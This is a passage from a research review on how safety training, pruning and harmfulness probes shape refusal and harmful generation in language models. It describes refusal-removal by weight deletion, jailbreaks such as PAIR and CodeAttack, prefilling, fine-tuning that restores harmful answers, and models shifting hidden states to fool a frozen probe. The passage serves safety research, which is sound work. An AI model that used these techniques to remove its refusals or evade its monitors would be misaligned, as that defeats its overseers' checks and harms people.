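The weights for harmful answers don't account for every kind of misbehaviour. The researchers also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice to study emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads to other subjects. Deleting the weights for harmful answers beforehand only occasionally limited this spread. Deleting weights chosen from the bad advice itself limited it much more, and the models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on.

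### Refusing to judge or explain

The detection and explanation results in the table depend on a workaround, because the pruned models often refused even to discuss a harmful request. After pruning, Qwen's refusals rose from 0 to 91 percent on detection prompts and from 1 to 99 percent on explanation prompts. Llama's rose from 2 to 18 percent and from 50 to 100 percent, respectively. Without the workaround, Qwen would seem to have lost both abilities.

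Orgad and colleagues again handled this with prefilling, giving both the pruned and unpruned models an opening suited to the task. Detection and explanation then recovered to the levels shown in the table. The researchers compare refusal to a gate in front of intact abilities, and say pruning made the gate overactive.

Prefilling makes the test easier because it forces a verdict from a model that would not have offered one. But the opening is the same for every request, so it can't supply the right verdict, and Qwen's verdicts still followed the harm in the requests. In the rule $a \times s > b$, pruning seems to lower $b$, the readiness to answer, so the model refuses even when the task itself is innocent.

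### A double dissociation

Damage that impairs one ability and spares another is called a single dissociation. It is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because the impaired ability may be harder. Writing a full answer takes more than saying "yes" or "no", so any damage might affect it first. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found this pattern in models pruned for compression. They often failed to produce an answer that they had given before pruning, but could still pick it from a list. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for Orgad and colleagues' models, which could still answer trivia questions and write fairly good explanations of harm.

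A double dissociation requires a second kind of damage with the opposite effect. Neuropsychologists look for this pattern in patients. If one patient understands speech but can hardly produce it, and another speaks fluently but understands little, their deficits can't both be explained by one ability being harder than the other.

Orgad and colleagues claim a double dissociation between harmful generation and refusal. The table shows that pruning the generation weights cut harmful answers but not refusals. To test the reverse, they pruned refusal in two ways. One deleted the weights with the most positive scores on harmful answers, which are the weights that work against such answers. The other used an earlier method from Boyi Wei and colleagues, which deletes about 2,600 times as many weights. The smaller deletion cut refusals from 85 to 6 percent in Llama and from 100 to 4 percent in Qwen,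 and the larger one cut them to 11 and 19 percent. After either deletion, the answers scored between 0.64 and 0.78 for harmfulness without any jailbreak.

This pattern is less conclusive than it would be for speech and comprehension, because refusing and answering are alternatives. If a single setting inside the model controlled the balance between them, damage could shift it toward more refusals and fewer harmful answers, or toward the reverse. The smaller refusal deletion strengthens this concern because it uses the same score as the generation deletion, with the sign reversed.

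A better test is to remove the refusals first and see whether pruning the generation weights still reduces harmful answers. With refusals removed and the opening of the answer supplied, pruning reduced Llama's harmfulness on AdvBench requests by up to 97.0 percent, while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points. A single setting that switches the model between refusing and answering wouldn't explain this reduction, because the refusals had already been removed.

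Refusal also depends on weights in a much narrower band of layers than harmful generation does. The researchers looked for the shortest run of layers in which pruning would have nearly the same effect as pruning across the whole model. For refusal, five to seven consecutive layers were enough in all three models. For harmful generation, Llama needed 16 of its 32 layers, and no run of half the layers was enough in either Qwen model. This difference makes it unlikely that refusal and harmful generation are two ends of one mechanism.

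The weights chosen for any two of the four abilities overlapped little. The Jaccard index, which is the number of weights two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them, was below 0.033 for every pair. Two sets of 100 weights with six in common would score 0.031. Pruning the weights for one ability still sometimes harmed another, so little overlap does not make two abilities independent.

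### Separation during alignment training

Orgad and colleagues argue that safety training makes harmful generation separable. In tests with prefilling, pruning that lowered trivia accuracy by at most 5 percentage points reduced harmfulness by 92.2 percent in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B but only 47.5 percent in the base model. The Qwen base models were an exception, with reductions above 93 percent, but they already refused or gave warnings in 40 to 48 percent of cases before pruning. This suggests that their original training data included examples of safe behaviour.

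OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, can be studied more closely because its developers released versions from each stage of training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness achieved without lowering trivia accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

| Stage of training | Prefilling only | Refusals removed, then prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | not tested |
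| After midtraining | 54.7% | not tested |
| After training on long texts | 77.6% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example replies. Pruning at that stage mostly strengthens refusal, since much of its effect disappears once refusals are removed. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of replies to make the better one more probable than the worse one. From this stage on, pruning damages the model's ability to generate harmful answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, resembles OLMo after supervised fine-tuning. Pruning reduced its harmfulness by 90.4 percent with prefilling alone, but by 39.7 percent when refusals were also removed.

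The OLMo sequence is good evidence that separability grows during training, but it doesn't show which part of the training causes the growth. The stages differ in both data and method, and all come from a single model. Orgad and colleagues say a controlled experiment would be needed. Model size also seems to matter, since they could not separate harmful generation from ordinary abilities in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

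### Recovery after 30 harmful examples

Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples restored much of their ability to produce harmful answers. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model about malware, fraud and poisons, so most of the relevant knowledge must have survived the pruning. This is a loss of access, meaning that the model still stores the knowledge but can't use it in its answers without further training.

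The recovery was incomplete, and the usual classifier's scores understated the difference. After the same fine-tuning, the unpruned model answered a request for a tool that generates fake reviews with a full technical specification, while the pruned one gave a name and a one-sentence description. The classifier scored these replies 0.95 and 0.81. The researchers therefore had another language model rate how useful each reply would be to a malicious person, from 1 to 10. The median for the unpruned models was 9, and the pruned models had many more replies rated between 1 and 4. Either deleting the weights removed some knowledge, or 30 examples were too few to restore full access to it.

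Ordinary training undid less of the effect of pruning. After fine-tuning on a general set of instructions, harmfulness was 0.30 for unpruned Llama and 0.04 for pruned Llama. The gap was smaller for Qwen2.5-32B, at 0.22 unpruned and 0.15 pruned.

### Deleting refusal instead of harmful generation

Pruning can show that certain weights are necessary for harmful generation, but not that they are sufficient. The rest of the model supplies the facts and the language, and the deleted weights may only help turn these into an answer.

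The main experiment is also the reverse of what happens when a model stops refusing. It shows that a model can recognise harm without being able to write harmful answers well, which doesn't imply that recognition survives when refusal is lost.

The models with pruned refusals are closer to that case, and they were clearly worse at detecting harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests each model labeled harmful.

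| Weights deleted | Llama, harmful requests | Llama, harmless requests | Qwen, harmful requests | Qwen, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 2 | 99 | 0 |
| Refusal, larger deletion | 99 | 63 | 18 | 12 |
| Refusal, smaller deletion | 99 | 39 | 63 | 0 |

After the larger deletion, Qwen's judgments of harmfulness were barely better than guessing. Its explanations of harm also became strange. For a request about pirating software, the explanation was that "pirate software" might mean software from pirate ships, and for one about building a botnet, it was the cost. Yong and Bach's reasoning models, by contrast, still classified nearly all harmful prompts as unsafe.

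One possible reason is that the larger deletion removes thousands of times more weights and damages other things too. But the smaller deletion also hurt detection, so some of the weights behind refusal may also help the model judge harm. Fine-tuning adjusts weights gradually and can leave those judgments intact, which deletion can't do if the weights are shared.

These stated verdicts may not match what a model represents internally. Orgad and colleagues also deleted the weights most important for detection in Qwen. The model then answered "No" 99 percent of the time when asked whether a harmful request was harmful, yet it still refused 81 percent of harmful requests. Unless it was now refusing almost everything, it was still responding to the harm that its answers denied. In Llama, the researchers found no weights whose deletion impaired detection without also reducing trivia accuracy and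 coherence. If recognising harm uses the same weights as understanding language in general, fine-tuning could hardly destroy it without ruining the model, which may be one reason probes so often find it afterwards.

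## Using the surviving harmfulness signal to restore refusals

A probe can find a difference between harmful and harmless requests even when the model doesn't use it. One way to test whether the difference is still usable is to train the model with a penalty on hidden states that a harmfulness probe flags, then check whether the harmful answers stop. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports this experiment on two models that answer harmful requests: Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal direction deleted, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which was released without a moderation mechanism. Harmful answers became much rarer in both, but the models hardly ever refused. They tended to misread the request as something harmless or produce incoherent text.

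*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an abstract from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, almost certainly describes the same project. It starts from the same two kinds of model, compares the same three ways of handling the probe, and reports the same failure and the same misread requests. Only their content links the two, but the match is close enough that they should count as one piece of evidence rather than a result and a replication.

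### Training against a probe

The researchers first fitted a probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies from BeaverTails, a labelled collection of model answers. They ran the replies through the model, recorded the hidden states at layer 19, and gave each token its reply's label. The probe turns a hidden state $h$ into a score $z(h)$, which is positive for harmful text.

At each training step, the model answers eight harmful and eight harmless requests, and the probe scores every token of its replies. The penalty is

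$$L_{\text{probe}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\left(0,\ 1 + z(h_t)\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. A token that scores 2 costs 3, one that scores −0.4 costs 0.6, and one that scores −1.5 costs nothing. The penalty vanishes once every token is clearly on the harmless side. No example of a refusal appears anywhere in this training.

A model could satisfy the penalty by writing nonsense, so a second term keeps it close to the starting model on harmless conversations. It compares the probabilities that the two models give each possible next token $w$:

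$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_w p_{\text{start}}(w)\log\frac{p_{\text{start}}(w)}{p_{\text{new}}(w)}$$

The term $L_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the starting model and the new one give the same probabilities. If the starting model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the term is 0.51. The full objective is $L_{\text{probe}} + \beta L_{\text{KL}}$, with $\beta$ set to 4 for Llama and 16 for Mistral.

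The experiment compares three regimes for the probe:

- A frozen probe keeps its original weights throughout.
- A continuously updated probe trains further after each step, on the same 1,500 replies as the changed model now represents them. The ICML abstract calls this "warm-retrained".
- A retrained probe starts again from scratch after each step. The abstract calls this "reinitialized".

The researchers also replaced the single linear probe with a set of 16 non-linear probes, which they call a polytope. The polytope flags a token if any of the 16 probes does.

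### Why a frozen probe fails

With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero while the replies stayed harmful. The hidden states of harmful and harmless text had shifted together, against the direction of the probe's weights, until the harmful ones crossed the threshold. The same thing happens in the first section's invented example, where every score drops by 6. A new linear probe could still separate the two kinds of text, with an AUC of 0.90 on Llama and 0.88 on Mistral, compared with 0.89 and 0.88 for the starting models.

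A shift of this kind is an easy way to reduce the penalty. It preserves the difference between harmful and harmless text, so later layers can probably keep producing the same answers. Once all the scores are below −1, the penalty has no further effect on training.

Updating the probe prevents this, because the next fit moves the threshold along with the hidden states. The probe's weight vector rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. The model could then lower the penalty either by writing text that it represents as harmless or by erasing the difference between how it represents harmful and harmless text. It seems to have done mainly the first, since new linear probes still reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90 after training with updated or retrained probes. The researchers describe this as consistent with Wehner and Fritz's earlier paper, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*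 (2025).

Hidden states can also shift past a probe's threshold when nobody trains the model against the probe. In Lee and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning runs, the old threshold performed worse the further the average score had moved, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

### Harmfulness before and after

The table gives the average StrongREJECT score on 40 harmful requests. The score measures, from 0 to 1, how fully a reply serves the request. For each run, the researchers considered only the versions that kept at least 95 percent of the starting model's performance on knowledge, maths and instruction-following, and picked the one that was least harmful on a different test set.

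| Model and probe | Before | Frozen | Continuously updated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, polytope | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Mistral, linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, polytope | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The original Llama, with its refusals in place, scored 0.09. Frozen probes had little effect and the other two regimes had a large one, but it is uncertain which of those two works better. In a later experiment on the same 40 requests, the Llama trained with an updated linear probe scored 0.35 and the one trained with a retrained polytope scored 0.38, instead of 0.22 for both.

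Training on example replies worked less well on Llama. Direct preference optimisation with 750 pairs of harmful and harmless replies reduced its score only to 0.52, and 5,000 pairs did no better. On Mistral, 750 pairs reduced the score to 0.15.

The new behaviour also persisted under prefilling, which often defeats ordinary refusals. The original Llama's score rose to 0.59, but the version trained with an updated polytope scored only 0.07. One likely reason is that the penalty applied to every token of the reply, so the model had to stay on the harmless side well past its opening words.

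However, explicit refusals did not return. They made up at most 1 percent of replies to harmful requests in the selected models with updated probes. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. When asked for a strategy for posting fake reviews, it promised one and then counted from 1 to 61. Broken text like this made up a large share of the replies, especially on Mistral. Because it is scored as harmless, Mistral's very low numbers partly reflect a damaged ability to answer, as in Orgad and colleagues' pruned models.

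The damage was at least selective. The trained models fully or partly refused no more than 6 percent of XSTest's harmless requests and kept most of their performance elsewhere. A model must rely on some internal difference between harmful and harmless requests to treat them this differently.

### Harmful text and harmful requests

It is less clear which difference the trained models rely on. The probes were trained on replies and scored only replies, so they show that the model recognises harmful text. Chua and colleagues found with jailbreaks that a model can recognise harmful text without having recognised the request as harmful.

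The bomb recipe suggests some sensitivity to the request, because the reply changes course in its first sentence, before there is any harmful text to recognise. But this may be a reaction to the word "bomb" more than to the harm, since a newly fitted probe gave that token its highest scores in a similar dessert recipe. Steering would be a better test. If subtracting the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token brought back the harmful answers, the new behaviour would depend on recognising the request as harmful.

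### Training harmfulness and refusal together

HARC, the method of Chua and colleagues, uses harm signals from both the request and the reply and trains the model to refuse explicitly. The main experiments start from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which still refuse harmful requests. HARC is therefore meant to keep an existing link between recognizing harm and refusing working under jailbreaks, which is easier than restoring a lost link.

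For a harmful request, the method measures two cosines. The first, $p_{\text{harm}}$, compares the hidden state at the last instruction token with the harmfulness direction. The second, $p_{\text{ref}}$, compares the state at a closing token of the template with the refusal direction. Both should reach at least 0.5:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}})$$

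A jailbreak that leaves the harm signal at 0.6 but pushes the refusal signal down to −0.1 would have a loss of 0 + 0.6. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive cosine similarity. A matching loss applies to the average hidden state of the first 32 reply tokens, using directions computed from replies. Chua and colleagues also train on refusal texts in the ordinary way and add a term, with ten times the weight, that keeps the model close to its starting version on harmless requests.

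The name stands for "Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling", but the formula raises each cosine separately on requests labeled harmful in the training data, and nothing in it makes refusal depend on the harm signal. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling arises indirectly, over many steps, as they recompute the directions every 200 steps. The two directions did become more similar in the trained layers (25 to 28 in Llama) and in the layers above.

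The next table shows harmfulness under four jailbreaks, before and after training. The figures are average ratings from a judging model, rescaled to 0–1, though Chua and colleagues call them attack success rates.

| Jailbreak | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (repeated rewording) | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
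| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| CodeAttack (request hidden in code) | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |

The models refused fewer of XSTest's harmless requests, so they did not become more cautious in general. The refusal rate on these requests fell from 10.9 to 3.5 percent in Llama and from 9.1 to 2.6 percent in Qwen. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the average over the four attacks fell from 0.618 to 0.064.

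The two directions produce only part of this improvement. Chua and colleagues also trained versions with only the refusal texts and the term for harmless requests. On three of the attacks, these versions lowered Llama's average from 0.492 to 0.233, while the full method lowered it to 0.120. On Qwen, the average fell from 0.631 to 0.400 without the directions and to 0.173 with them. The directions therefore account for about 30 percent of the total reduction on Llama and about half on Qwen.

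CodeAttack is the attack that HARC handles poorly. Its requests look harmless to these models, with hidden states almost at right angles to both directions. Chua and colleagues say that the loss therefore gives such states almost no push. The formula implies the opposite. For a hidden state of length $\|h\|$ at an angle $\theta$ to a direction, the gradient of the cosine has size

$$\frac{\sin\theta}{\|h\|}$$

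which is largest at a right angle. A more plausible explanation is that the training requests included none of the attack prompts. What the model learned from plain harmful requests could then carry over to PAIR, which already activated one of the two signals, but not to code that the model represents much as it does harmless text. Chua and colleagues' broader point still stands, since HARC strengthens a harm signal that already exists and can't easily create one.

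The protection is also thin. About 160 harmful examples were enough to return the trained Llama to its baseline behaviour under attack.

### Reviving an old link or building a new one

Both projects show that a harm signal can guide training towards safer answers. That training may have reactivated the original link from harm to refusal, or it may have built a new one.

In the earlier example of a weakened link, the rule was $a \times s > b$, with $a = 0.3$, $s = 9$ and $b = 4$. Repair training could raise $a$ to 0.5, or it could leave $a$ at 0.3 and add a second link of strength 0.2 from the same signal to another way of withholding the answer. In both cases the total is 4.5, which exceeds $b$, so the harmful answers stop.

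The results from probe training mostly point to a new link. Llama's old link led to explicit refusals, and the trained model produced almost none. The new behaviour also survived a second attempt to delete the refusal direction. Scores for the models trained with updated probes changed by −0.03 to +0.07, while the same procedure raised the original Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.76. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the deletion program searches for the version of the model with the fewest refusals, and there are few to remove in a model that already hardly refuses.

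A further experiment gives stronger evidence against the idea that probe training revived the old mechanism. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 400 harmless conversations. The score of the Llama trained with an updated polytope rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama's barely moved, from 0.11 to 0.12. A revived mechanism would probably have been about as durable as it was before. The researchers suggest that further training overrides the small weight correction that produces the new behaviour, but they have not tested this.

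Experiments that involve no new training give better evidence of an old link. Lee and colleagues ran an original model and its harmfully fine-tuned copy on the same text, and replaced the copy's hidden states at one layer with the original's. Refusals returned once that layer was deep enough, around layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. States from a harmless request had almost no such effect. The last part of the old link evidently still works, since the copy's upper layers can turn a suitable state into a refusal. However, the original's state contains everything that model had computed by that layer, possibly including its decision to refuse, so the experiment doesn't show whether the copy's own harm signal can reach that last part.

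Lee and colleagues also restored refusals in four models by removing the two largest components of the fine-tuning update. The fine-tuning runs had been short and had changed only the attention weights. Because the repair only removed part of the update, it can't have built anything new. On Llama, it failed against an attacker who spread the update over more components.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, write the original model's refusal direction $r$ back into the fine-tuned weights. In the simplest version, the output $h$ of a weight matrix becomes

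$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r \cdot h)\,r$$

which amplifies whatever part of the output already lies along the old direction. On a medical version of Llama 2, this reduced the success of an attack with optimised nonsense suffixes from 31 to 4 percent. The fine-tuned model's own refusal direction, inserted at the same layer, reduced it only to 25 percent. The old direction evidently still worked, but this model had never stopped refusing plain harmful requests, so the old link had only weakened.

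Running the same repair training on a model that never refused would separate the two explanations. Mistral is close to such a model, and it improved at least as much as Llama, so the effect doesn't require an old link. But the two models differ in family, in the value of $\beta$ and in how they came to comply. In addition, Llama lost its refusals when a direction was deleted, which is a different kind of damage from harmful fine-tuning.

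A cleaner version would give two copies of one base model the same instruction training, but include refusals in the data for only one. Both would then go through the same harmful fine-tuning and the same training against updated probes. If the copy that once refused recovered faster, returned to its old wording, or lost its new safety when researchers deleted its original refusal direction, the old link between the harmfulness signal and refusal would be the better explanation. If both copies improved at the same pace and in the same way, the training would have built a new link.

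The copy that never refused would probably have a usable harm signal. Lee and colleagues found that probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in three base models without safety training (AUC 0.907 to 0.944) as in the chat models built on them (0.946 to 0.976).

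## Whether harmfulness probes detect harm or wording

If probes work almost as well on base models as on chat models, most of what they detect doesn't come from safety training. They may not be detecting harm either, because researchers usually take harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which also differ in vocabulary, length and phrasing. Lee and colleagues tested how much these differences matter with a classifier that uses only the words of a request and no language model. It separated the harmful requests in AdvBench from the ordinary instructions in Alpaca, a common source of harmless requests, with an AUC of 0.992.

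A test on that pair can hardly show that a probe detects more than words. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used the pair to compare Llama-3-8B with two versions trained to give safer replies. The two sets of requests stayed easy to separate even though the models' replies differed in safety. The paper claims only that the training preserves "accessible distinctions between these input sets", which is about the strongest claim such a test can support.

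### Accuracy on unfamiliar requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough case against probes in *False Sense of Security*. They trained classifiers on last-layer hidden states at the final token, using Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The classifiers were more than 98 percent accurate when the test requests came from the same collections as the training requests.

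In a harder test, each probe was trained on Alpaca and one harmful collection, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and then tested on collections that were not in its training data. The table shows the percentage of requests that some of these probes classified correctly.

| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) | Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
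| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 7.5 | 15.2 | 94.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 94.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 79.2 |

Wang and colleagues report drops of 15 to 99 percentage points. The large drops all occurred on harmful requests, and some probes lost only 4 to 14 points on Dolly.

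These figures depend on the probe's threshold. A probe that labels nearly everything harmless would score close to zero on HarmBench and close to 100 on Dolly, even if it still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. The threshold can't fully explain these results, though, because the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama flagged harmless requests more often than harmful ones, 5.4 percent of Dolly compared with 0.5 percent of HarmBench. The first probe in the table did better, flagging 29 percent of HarmBench and 14 percent of Dolly.

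One possible reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of commands. A probe trained on this pair could get nearly everything right by separating questions from commands. It would then classify AdvBench prompts as harmless, because they are also mostly commands, and flag some of Dolly's ordinary questions as harmful.

### What the probes had learned

Wang and colleagues ran several tests to find out what the probes were using. They first trained simple classifiers that count only words and short phrases. On familiar data, these were 84 to 100 percent accurate, with most above 95. Wording was therefore enough to do well on these collections, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on it.

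The next test changed the meaning of the harmful requests but kept their form. GPT-4o replaced the harmful words with harmless ones, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 percent of these cleaned requests as harmless. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench still flagged 79 percent of the cleaned AdvBench requests as harmful.

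GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned requests, keeping the harmless meaning but changing the sentence patterns. The same Llama probe classified 96 percent of them correctly, up from 20.6 percent. Accuracy for the other models and collections in this test ranged from 82.7 to 100 percent. Since the requests were harmless before and after rephrasing, the probes must have been responding to their wording.

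This is strong evidence that form affects the probes, but it doesn't show that harm has no effect. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that look or sound like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some cleaned requests may read like thinly disguised harmful ones. The rephrasing test used only harmless requests, so a probe that classifies any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would have done just as well. Rephrasing the original harmful requests in the same way would show whether the probes can recognise harm in a new form.

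The probes also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40 to 80 percent of XSTest's harmless requests. Using another layer didn't help. Even in the first layer, where the model has done little processing, probes were 94 to 98 percent accurate on familiar data, but they also failed on new data.

Wang and colleagues then asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe. The models correctly judged 96.5 to 100 percent of the requests in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, without training on those collections. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to capture it. A probe's accuracy is therefore not a reliable measure of whether a model recognises harm. But the direct questions didn't cover the cleaned requests or XSTest, so the models' answers may also depend partly on alarming words.

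### Alarming words in both groups

Putting the same alarming words in both harmful and harmless requests makes it harder for a probe to rely on wording alone. XSTest does this by pairing types of harmless request with harmful contrasts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests to train probes on four base models, and tested each probe on types of request left out of its training.

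The probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728. So on XSTest, the hidden states contain information that a simple text classifier misses.

Much of this advantage disappeared on requests from another benchmark, OR-Bench. Its harmless requests sound harmful, and its harmful ones are requests that moderation systems judged toxic. The last column shows how many of the harmless requests each probe flagged at its default threshold.

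| Base model | Probe AUC on XSTest | Probe AUC on OR-Bench | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

The text classifier scored 0.640 on OR-Bench, 0.03 below the probe on Llama but 0.20 below the probe on the largest Qwen. The probes flagged 59 to 81 percent of the toxic requests and at most 3 percent of ordinary Alpaca instructions. They seem to detect a mixture of harm and the appearance of harm. Because the labels come from moderation systems, some requests labeled harmless may be harmful by another standard.

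### Carrying a probe to a successor model

The study mainly tested whether a probe trained on a base model still works on models developed from it. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two models developed from its base model: the developer's chat model and the reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of R1. The direction from safe to unsafe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

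The earlier formula, in which a fixed probe's signal shrinks with the cosine of the angle, predicts that the probes would keep 82 to 86 percent of the separation in the reasoning models. They kept 88 to 98 percent, possibly because some of the rotation is in directions that hardly affect the probe's score.

The rotation wasn't specific to harm either. Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a request starts with "How". In the reasoning models, these turned about as far as the harm direction. Tian and colleagues measured an average turn of 54.4 degrees after harmful fine-tuning. The same control would show whether that turn was unusual or whether most directions in those models turned as far.

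Thresholds were much less reliable than rankings. A threshold that caught 90 percent of XSTest's unsafe requests caught only 19 to 34 percent of OR-Bench's toxic ones. At the default threshold, the probes also flagged more of OR-Bench's harmless requests in the reasoning models, 38 to 68 percent of them.

These successors differ from models trained to fulfil harmful requests, and Tsatsos did not measure refusals. But Yin and colleagues found that some of the reasoning models answer many harmful requests, so a probe from the base model can at least keep its ranking in a model that refuses unreliably.

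### Comparing probes with other readers of the text

Probes have even less of an advantage over better text classifiers. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared the two on 15 chat models, using rewritten requests that included persuasive and jailbreak versions. At the last instruction token, a word-based classifier ranked harm better than Zhao and colleagues' original Latent Guard in every model. Trained probes did better than Latent Guard, but only about as well as classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small separate model computes from the text.

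This tie means that the probes detected little about harm that couldn't also be detected with a much smaller model. It doesn't show that the probes detect only wording, because sentence embeddings also capture some meaning.

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether a harm score depends on the model it comes from. For models A and B, they took the requests that one refused and the other answered. They then computed

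$$\Pi = \text{AUC}_A + \text{AUC}_B - 1$$

where each AUC measures how well a model's score predicts its own refusals on those requests. Suppose both models give the same scores, and these predict A's refusals with an AUC of 0.6. B refuses exactly the requests that A answers, so its AUC is 0.4 and $\Pi$ is 0. A positive value means that the scores follow each model's own decisions. The models' own probability of opening with a refusal gave values of 0.45 to 0.49.

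The scores were largely shared across models and independent of each model's refusals at the last instruction token, but followed each model's own decision at the last prompt token. This supports the separation Zhao and colleagues reported, but makes the harm signal look less distinctive. If many models share it and a text classifier can match it, it may survive fine-tuning because it is part of how a model represents ordinary language.

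### What base models already represent

The second objection applies even if probes do detect harm. If a base model already separates harmful from harmless requests, finding the same separation after harmful fine-tuning would not show whether the effects of safety training survived.

Lee and colleagues provide the best test of whether probes detect harm or wording. They took 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests from a single collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, rather than making the easy comparison between AdvBench and Alpaca. They gave each base model and its chat version identical tokens. A word-based classifier scored at most 0.846, while a probe in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.944 on the base model and 0.972 on the chat model. Nearly four fifths of the probe's advantage over the word-based classifier was therefore present before safety training. They conclude that the surviving separability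 is a property of the pretrained representation.

Wang and colleagues found little difference between base and chat models on unfamiliar data too. Probes on three base models were right for 33.1 to 46.7 percent of AdvBench requests, compared with 34.2 to 43.4 percent for the chat versions. Probes did better on the base models of Llama and Qwen and on the chat version of Gemma, although the paper describes the chat versions as marginally better.

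The same problem affects refusal. Some base models decline many harmful requests when the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant, though less often than chat models do. The Qwen base models that Orgad and colleagues tested often refused or gave warnings even after a compliant opening. Chat training may therefore strengthen an existing tendency to refuse rather than create it.

A base model is an imperfect control, however, because the label "base model" doesn't guarantee that it has seen no safety data. Recent base models may have learned refusals from chatbot conversations in their training text, and developers sometimes filter that text for safety. Chatbot conversations can't explain all base model refusals, since the original Llama, whose training text predates ChatGPT, also declines many harmful requests.

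Despite this objection, a working probe can be evidence that a model recognises harm, even if the model learned about harm from ordinary text. The objection matters more for claims about safety training, because a working probe is poor evidence that anything added by that training survived. In the rule $a \times s > b$, most of the signal $s$ seems to come from the base model, while safety training may mainly strengthen the link $a$, which a probe doesn't measure.

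### How safety training widens the separation

Safety training also changes the representation. In an earlier study, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models on an artificial language in which each input combined an operation with material to apply it to. Whether an input was unsafe depended on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". The models learned to carry out safe instructions and produce a special empty token for unsafe ones.

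For an activation $a$, the researchers compared its distances from the average unsafe and average safe activations:

$$\tau = \|a - \mu_{\text{unsafe}}\| - \|a - \mu_{\text{safe}}\|$$

A safe input at distances 7 and 4 scores 3, and an unsafe one at distances 3 and 8 scores −5, so the separation between them is 8. The average separation over many inputs grew with safety training, and grew more with stronger methods. The researchers found a similar pattern when they compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with their chat versions, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions.

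They also changed how much of the safety training's weight update they applied:

$$W_{\alpha} = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

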